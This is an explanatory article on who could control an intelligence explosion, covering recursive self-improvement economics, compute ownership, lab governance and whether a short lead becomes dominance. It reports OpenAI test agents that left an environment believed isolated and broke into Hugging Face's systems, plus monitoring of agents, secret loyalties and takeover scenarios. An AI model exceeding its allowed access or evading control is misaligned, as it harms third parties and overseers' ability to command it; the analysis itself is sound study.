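# Who would control an intelligence explosion, and what historical comparisons suggest

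## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it mean to control one?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, accelerating progress in artificial intelligence, driven by AI systems that improve AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. It became a practical subject in the mid-2020s, when the companies that build the most capable systems began using them for a growing share of their own research.

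If an intelligence explosion happened, much would depend on who directed it. The leading project, meaning the organisation that trains and runs the most capable AI system at a given time, might pull ahead of everyone else in a technology that speeds up other technologies. That project could be a private company, a government programme or a joint venture of several states. People often try to judge what would follow by looking at precedents: the chartered trading companies that came to rule territory, the Spanish and Portuguese conquests, industrial Britain, the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, and Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. How well any of these fits depends on what an intelligence explosion is and what it means to control one.

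### Good's argument and the feedback loop

Good (1965) made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. A writer for Gizmodo observed that people who quote the passage usually leave that condition out.

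In a present-day AI company the loop would run like this. AI systems propose changes to the way the company trains its models, write the code and run the experiments. The company trains a new model with the changes that worked. The new model is a better researcher, so it finds further changes sooner, and the cycle starts again. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, puts the main delay in the cycle at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. (Similar loops could run, more slowly, through the design and manufacture of chips.)

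Progress has to keep accelerating to count as an intelligence explosion. A company can double its pace by buying more chips or hiring more people, but its pace levels off when the buying and hiring do. Even fully automating research might speed up progress only once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research. If doubling the research input more than doubles the output, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If it less than doubles the output, progress slows down again.

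Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a formal test. ("Recursive self-improvement" is the industry's usual name for the loop, though people use it for anything from slight AI assistance to full automation.) The nine economists hold fixed everything that enters from outside, such as human labour and chips, and ask whether growth still speeds up. They consider a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, which means that a model reaches the same capability with about 1% less compute, or computing power. That rise affects the rate of new discoveries in two ways, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

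direct effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new discoveries) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. The bracketed term is the new loop through AI, and it has to make up the difference. Good skipped over this requirement when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if a machine surpassed every human researcher, ideas could become harder to find faster than the machine improved, or it could run short of chips for experiments.

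Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by treating an improvement somewhat as an epidemiologist treats an infection, asking whether each one leads to more than one other. In this model, rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of an explosion. Money and staff can produce fast progress without amplification, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary growth. Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none of them does so alone. Suppose each gain at one of two firms leads to 0.8 further gains at that firm and, through published papers, shared software or departing staff, 0.3 at the other. Neither firm reaches 1 alone, but together they reach 1.1, and the resulting explosion would initially have no single owner.

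A small experiment from November 2026 shows that an AI model can improve itself without a self-reinforcing loop. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six American universities let an openly available model edit its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but every session restarted from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one. Wider experimental evidence is also limited. Wen (2026) surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found systems that keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but no reliable acceleration.

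### What AI does in AI research now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the last step before full autonomy, where the system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found full autonomy in none of the work it measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledged that the field has no standard method for such counts and that using AI to grade AI-generated work carries risks.

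OpenAI published a comparable account on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) had an estimated success rate of 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, rather than from more capable models. Agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. The ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited humans with every central idea. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described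 ideas they had worked out in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI improves as a result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, tried to measure this in an 11-week assessment of Anthropic, published in November. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year, but judged that AI could not yet make very large, fully autonomous contributions to the key stages of training.

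In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) fairly objects that Anthropic commissioned this report and removed from the public version the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic was days away from a stock-market launch at the time. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% figure. Even if the pace really is 1.9 times the old one, this could be a one-time jump from automation rather than the start of continued acceleration.

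On that last question, the best available estimate is a rough one from September by Cunningham and colleagues. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past data, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort produces 1% more efficiency. The loop then sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. At 15%, a 1% efficiency gain makes research about 1% more productive (0.065 × 15%), which is enough to produce another 1% gain. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at around 9%. At that rate, a 1% gain leads to a further 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and the gains continue to shrink toward zero.

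But the 9% figure has been rising, and METR's November result gives some reason to think it has risen further. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. A reasonable reading of the evidence to the end of November 2026 is that AI now substantially speeds up AI research at the leading companies, but that nobody has shown the process to be self-sustaining.

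Few people can know when that changes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that standard capability tests may not reflect how far real research has been automated. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, adds that public evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. People outside the company who hope to control an intelligence explosion may therefore learn of it late.

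### Takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage

The point at which it would be too late to act depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capabilities rise once AI does most of the research that improves AI. One measure is the growth of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the effective compute used in training had recently been doubling about every three months. It suggested a theoretical limit around a hundred times faster, or a doubling roughly every day, but did not predict that progress would reach it. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the view of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks a gradual rise is more likely, with AI becoming steadily more useful to researchers. Governments and rivals would then have time to respond.

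The most extreme prize in an intelligence explosion is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological or other lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A company whose model is six months ahead of every competitor's has a lead, but it has a decisive strategic advantage only if nobody, including its own government and foreign armies, could stop it from imposing its will. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sketches what this might involve: a project that automates almost the whole economy, disarms other military powers without bloodshed and prevents anyone else from building a comparable system. The note is openly speculative and says that nobody yet knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. People also disagree about whether a lead of months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage.

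### Five parts of control

"Control" of an AI system covers at least five different things.

Possession is the most tangible form of control. Whoever has a model's weights and enough computers can run it. A thief can copy weights like any other file, but a large stock of chips is hard to hide because it sits in buildings and draws power.

Someone also has to decide what the model is trained to do and whom it obeys. Forethought expects that by default the project's governing board would have the final say over the document that sets out the model's intended behaviour. Through that document, the board would also shape the later systems that the model helps to build. In practice, far fewer people may make the decision, since a handful of staff carry out the training.

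Legislatures, courts and regulators have legal authority over the holder. They can license a project, fine it, order it to stop or transfer its ownership. Their orders work as long as the holder complies or somebody can compel it to.

Police and armies supply that compulsion through physical force, which they can use against a data centre and the people who run it. Foreign states have such force too. To gain access to a model, they could threaten war or cut off the supplies that chipmaking depends on.

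The remaining part is whether the system does as it is told. This depends on the machine itself, not on any contract or statute, so people have to check it. Anthropic's own figures, as reported by Mint, show the scale of that work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its busiest internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. Out of more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Human reviewers saw about 50 high-priority cases a week. The figures do not show how many actions the monitor should have blocked but did not.

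These parts can easily belong to different parties. For example, a Californian company might rent its chips in a data centre in a Persian Gulf state. The company would own the model's weights, but the data centre's owner could switch off the machines. A few senior researchers would decide what the model will refuse to do and whose instructions it puts first. Congress could pass laws that bind the company, while the soldiers nearest the data centre would answer to another government. Training might also have given the model tendencies that none of these parties intended.

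### The candidates

Forethought says a company, a country or a coalition of countries could be the first to build an AI system that matches humans in all areas. A list of who might control an intelligence explosion needs two more entries.

A company already possesses the AI systems and can train them, while a government has law and force and would have to acquire the systems and the ability to train them by regulation, purchase or seizure. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely of its three candidates to become a world government, because the state can watch it grow and use law or force to step in.

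A person or faction inside the company could also gain control, rather than the company itself. If the system were personally loyal to the chief executive, he or she would no longer need the board, the shareholders or most of the staff. Anyone who could secretly change what the model is trained to do might gain the same power without holding any office.

The oldest proposal is control by a group of states. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would probably decide to connect themselves into one, which he called a possible route to world government. In that second scenario, the machines would make the decision rather than either government.

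The last candidate is nobody. If the system does not obey, the other four parts of control may count for little. An incident in July 2026 showed that a developer cannot take obedience for granted. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in what it believed to be an isolated environment, and hundreds of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the account OpenAI published in August, it found four days later that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The company then moved to contain them and, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, paused some training. OpenAI regained command, and the episode was far from a machine takeover, but the company had lost command of agents in a test it designed itself.

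## Who holds what an intelligence explosion would need?

To improve AI quickly, a project needs good algorithms and many chips. Eventually it would also need better chips and the factories to make them. No single company or country holds all of these today. Which holders matter most depends on how much of this work must speed up for AI progress to keep accelerating.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

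In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and other methods for training AI. Forethought adds two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them; and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

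The loops would probably start in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, inside companies that can use their own researchers' work as training data. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to the next, outside the AI companies, and new hardware needs physical tests. Production needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly. Each loop would keep running when the next one joined it, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion:

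| Kind | Loops at work | Main delays | Odds that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute | Actors it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software only | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the US |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Also many months to bring new technology into factories and print new chips | About 75% | About 18 factors of ten | The same owners, plus chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
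| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Also years to build new factories | About 90% | About 23 factors of ten | All of these, plus countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states |

These numbers are the authors' judgements, which they call very rough. The odds, including the 50% for a software explosion, apply only if AI already does almost all the relevant work and neither regulation nor conflict gets in the way. The 50% is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026, because people still did much of the research then.

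The software figure draws on an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency. If AI supplies all the effort, and the effort grows in step with efficiency, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. A six-month doubling would be followed by one of a little over five months. But the plausible range for the estimate runs from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, the next doubling would take about 17 months, and progress would keep slowing.

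The evidence for chips looks stronger. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. But some of that research input was equipment rather than thought, and chips are getting closer to physical limits, so the paper estimates only a 65% chance that the chip technology loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It estimates an 80% chance for the chip production loop. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, and any improvement in the robots raises the return further, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

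Estimates of the room for growth are even more speculative. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts might take 10<sup>29</sup> computing operations to train, while a human learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>. Matching human efficiency would gain five factors of ten, and Forethought guesses that software could gain another seven by surpassing the brain's efficiency. Better chip technology might add six, but only about two of those are possible with current kinds of chip. Producing more chips might add five, using energy captured on Earth. If capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has in the past, the 12 factors of ten from software alone would be worth about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

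A software explosion concentrates power the most because the leading project could carry it out with chips already installed. Chipmakers could refuse to sell the project more chips, but they could not take back those already delivered. The software loop also has the shortest delays, so rivals and governments would have the least time to respond. Whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms would improve fastest and could pull further ahead with each cycle. Forethought thinks a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company.

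An AI-technology explosion would give more people influence. The leading project might design a much better chip, but it would still need a factory to make it, and the factory's owner and host government could demand something in return. In a full-stack explosion, the project would also need mines, power stations and construction sites. Countries that can build quickly and have permissive regulation would gain, and Forethought suspects this might favour authoritarian governments.

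The explosions could also follow one another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and further progress has to wait for hardware. A company that had dominated the software stage would then need its suppliers again.

### Chips and compute

The inputs are spread over several industries and countries:

| Input | Main holders | Government with the most direct authority |
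|---|---|---|
| Leading closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX (which bought Elon Musk's xAI) | United States |
| Leading Chinese models, many with published weights | Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | China |
| Large AI data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | United States over the owners; the host country over the buildings |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD; Huawei in China | United States; China over Huawei |
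| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML | Netherlands |

Compute is the easiest of these to count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else, including China, the Gulf states, Europe and other American companies, owned the remaining 29%. The estimates do not cover every owner, but the American lead is too large for modest errors to erase.

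Google owned the most computing power, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs for itself. A summary of Epoch's figures on longform.social lists the other companies' totals in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over one million.

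OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. These developers were increasing their share, but a project on the verge of an intelligence explosion could still have grown quickly by renting chips that other customers were using, if the cloud companies had agreed.

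Forethought expects the owners of chips and algorithms to control a software explosion, but different companies often own the two. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. These cloud providers could cut either developer off from most of its compute, even if their contracts forbade it. Google has the most complete position, with a leading laboratory, its own chip designs and the largest stock of compute, although its laboratory gets only part of that compute. SpaceX also has both a developer and chips, but both it and Google rely on other companies to make their chips.

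The developers also have financial ties to their suppliers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom bought $26 billion more when Anthropic went public in November.

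These stakes do not give their holders matching control. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the class of Anthropic shares intended mainly for strategic partners carries no general vote. A supplier's power comes from what it can withhold. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it. In a shortage, Google would have to choose between renting chips to Anthropic and giving them to its own researchers.

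Nvidia's position would weaken in a software explosion and strengthen in the other two. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute and that about half of the company's revenue from leading AI chips in 2023–2025 came from the five big American owners. Once those chips are in a customer's data centre, Nvidia cannot easily decide who uses them. The same applies to TSMC and ASML, whose refusal to supply a project would hurt it most when it needed a new generation of hardware. Governments can use these bottlenecks too, as the United States and its allies do when they restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

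### The gap between developers

A developer can have plenty of compute and still lack the best algorithms. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, while Chinese developers have published many of theirs, so anyone can download and run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these open-weight models were about four months behind the best models.

This also gives a rough upper limit on the gap between the leading companies. If the best open-weight model is as good as the leader's was four months ago, any company with a better model is less than four months behind. At the pace Forethought described in 2025, with effective compute doubling every three months, a four-month lead means about 2.5 times as much effective compute.

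Commercial evidence from 2026 also suggests a close contest. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* gives valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. In June, an analyst quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026) thought OpenAI was losing its early lead among consumers and businesses to Google and Anthropic. But valuations and market position don't measure how good the companies' models are at AI research, and customers can switch because of price or convenience.

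The gap between companies' internal models would matter most, because those models would do the AI research, but it is also the hardest to see. Companies can use a model internally before they release it, or without ever releasing it. Two companies might release equally good products while one was using a much better system internally. Comparing public models would not reveal this gap until the company released the better system or something built with it.

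Open weights also help a follower less than the four-month figure implies, because large-scale AI research requires enough chips to run thousands of copies of a model and many more for experiments. A small country or a criminal group could download the weights and still be unable to start an intelligence explosion. A large Chinese company with its own data centres would be better placed. Developers could also stop releasing open models, because one whose models had begun to improve themselves quickly would have good reason not to publish the next one.

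### Who can give orders inside the companies

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive manages the staff. A shareholder with enough votes can therefore replace the people who decide how to train and use a model. At several leading American developers, founders have kept enough votes to do this while selling shares to the public.

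Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Alphabet's founders also hold shares with extra votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's stock-market listing in 2026 concentrated power with Elon Musk. Other shareholders can object to a decision but have little power to change it. For years Meta resisted investors who raised policy issues at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

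**Anthropic** has split control between its founders and a trust, and it changed the terms for its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders now belong to a separate company, Founder LLC, which holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The members decide by majority how to cast those votes, so any four of them control the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Each founder also keeps about 3.2% of the ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the seven have roughly 22% of the ordinary shares and 61% of the votes.

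Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to stop commercial pressure from overriding the company's mission. It has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and a special share lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. At first it could elect only one director out of five, with more to follow (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported a new appointment in October, a month before the listing.

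Most accounts say the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. But according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust nominates the fourth with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. That director would break a tie between the trust's other three directors and the three whom shareholders elect, so the founders may be able to block the appointment that gives the trust its majority.

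In October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that one of the trust's four seats was vacant and that the chief executive could break a tied vote. If the company has kept the tie-breaking rule since the listing, a long dispute over the fourth director could leave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the deciding vote.

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to act through its directors, and the founders might respond by trying to abolish the trust. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that abolishing it requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warns that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute about delaying a model for safety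 tests. But any one founder could block the trust's abolition by withholding approval.

Before the listing, investors had more power over the trust. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of investors get rid of the trust. They think investors had good reason to want one. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's also had independent guardians of its social mission, and Fried and Reiter conclude that these guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The new terms protect Anthropic's trust better against outside investors but make it more dependent on the founders.

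A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls **OpenAI**. The Foundation owns only 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, without deciding on a date. Its talks with the Trump administration about a stake could make the government a shareholder too.

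The same people hold many of the seats on both boards, which makes it harder for the Foundation to act as an outside check. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a staff group advises on each model's risks. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the safety committee has to step in if it disagrees.

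OpenAI's board has used its most important legal power, the power to dismiss the chief executive, once. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors put pressure on the company. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

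The employees could have this effect because OpenAI needed them. If AI did most of the research, a walkout would harm the company much less. A board could then remove a chief executive without losing the ability to train models. But if the systems obeyed the chief executive, the directors might have to ask a court or the cloud companies to enforce their decision.

A software explosion could also progress a long way using models only inside the company, before anyone had to approve a release. The OpenAI committee can require changes to safety procedures as well as halt releases, so it might be able to intervene at this stage, but only if it knew what the researchers were running. At Anthropic, it is unclear who makes the final decision even on a release. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide.

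## Can a lead of a few months become lasting dominance?

The top AI companies are probably less than four months apart. That would be a small lead in most industries, but it could matter much more in an intelligence explosion, because a company could do far more research each month.

### From months to capability

Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival on the same path. At the normal pace of research, its systems are ahead by three months of progress. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the same three-month lead amounts to 30 months of progress at the normal pace.

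In 2025, effective compute was estimated to double every three months. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead has twice the effective compute of its closest rival. If the doublings came ten times as fast, the same lead would span ten doublings, giving the developer about 1,000 times as much.

How soon the rival reaches the leader's present position depends on its own speed. If its research is also ten times as fast, it gets there in three months. Treating a three-month lead as a 30-month lead assumes that the rival does not speed up at all and copies nothing, which is the only case in which it would need 30 months.

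*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one doctrine that expects the first developer of superhuman AI to dominate everyone else. Its proponents argue that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow, making even a small lead insurmountable. The gap in capability could plausibly grow this way, but the time by which others trail the leader may stay the same or shrink.

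The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo once confused the two and later corrected himself in public. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he started from Paul Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years, which he thought a technology project could achieve. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 30%, even in this relatively gradual takeoff.

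In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had mixed up a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 100 ideas that its rival lacks is a year ahead if the rival acquires 100 ideas a year. If everyone's pace rises tenfold, the rival acquires 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the project would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

Kokotajlo compared projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks. A project can therefore keep its lead only if it makes a large part of the progress itself and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of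 a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to keep its lead.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Whoever leads in AI would still have to turn that lead into power over other people. Conquest is one way. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a peaceful one, in which the leading country might grow so fast that everyone else's economy became insignificant, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

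In recent history, economies have grown at a roughly constant percentage rate. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can automate both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and pay for still more workers. In his simplest model, a country's output Y after t years is:

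Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Y0 is the country's starting output, and k sets how strongly the size of an economy affects its growth. At any moment, the growth rate is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. With k = 0.01, two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1 grow at 2% and 1% a year to begin with, and then diverge:

| Year | Output of the larger country | Output of the smaller country | Larger country's share of the total |
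|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it cannot describe a real economy for that long. The smaller country reaches an output of 2 that year, which is where the larger one started. It is always 50 years behind, but because growth keeps accelerating, the same lag produces a larger and larger gap in output.

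Growth would have to become very fast for this to produce dominance. Davidson imagines a country whose output is 50% larger than another's. At today's growth rate of about 3%, the larger economy is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

### Davidson's four objections

Davidson tests his argument against four objections, beginning with trade. Countries that trade a lot with each other grow together, so in his model the winner is the largest trading bloc rather than the largest country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If everyone had the same AI, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest alone. Davidson thinks an AI lead could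 take the US past that point, much as industrialisation raised Britain's share. By his figures, the US and its allies together already produce slightly more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, either. If the US suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could withstand the loss. In his example, a sudden break cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level, so the leader keeps its share. With output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

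But this example assumes the break hurts both sides equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output, and its output drops to a third of its former level while everyone else's drops only to two-thirds. The leader's share falls to about 43%, and the others can now outgrow it.

Davidson takes technological diffusion most seriously. This is the spread of a technology from its inventor to others through sale, copying, publication or theft. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the US for long periods. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, even though OpenAI did not publish the model. Rivals can also train models on the output of one they rent, and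 take apart any chip or robot they buy.

Companies in the leading country would spread much of the technology themselves, because it would be profitable. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build advanced robots in existing factories. Both sides would gain, since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the US. But the robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make the US poorer in the short term and might send customers to Chinese AI companies.

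Recent experience supports the objection. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the US had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. The US also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. These advantages did not produce a durable lead in capability. But progress in those years depended on how fast human researchers worked, and rivals might not be able to copy advances as quickly as AI researchers could make them.

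The last objection Davidson raises is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who saw this coming might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this fear would always stop them. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, could hold a group of countries together, and a national government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away. Members might also take the risk, or use AI to make promises they could not later break.

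Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the US and its allies are the most likely to try this, by extending their restrictions on chip sales to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. He is unsure whether either would succeed.

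Even a successful country might lose its lead, because it would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's resources while it was still ahead. It is less clear that a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of those resources, because other countries would have good reason to resist.

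### Could one company do it?

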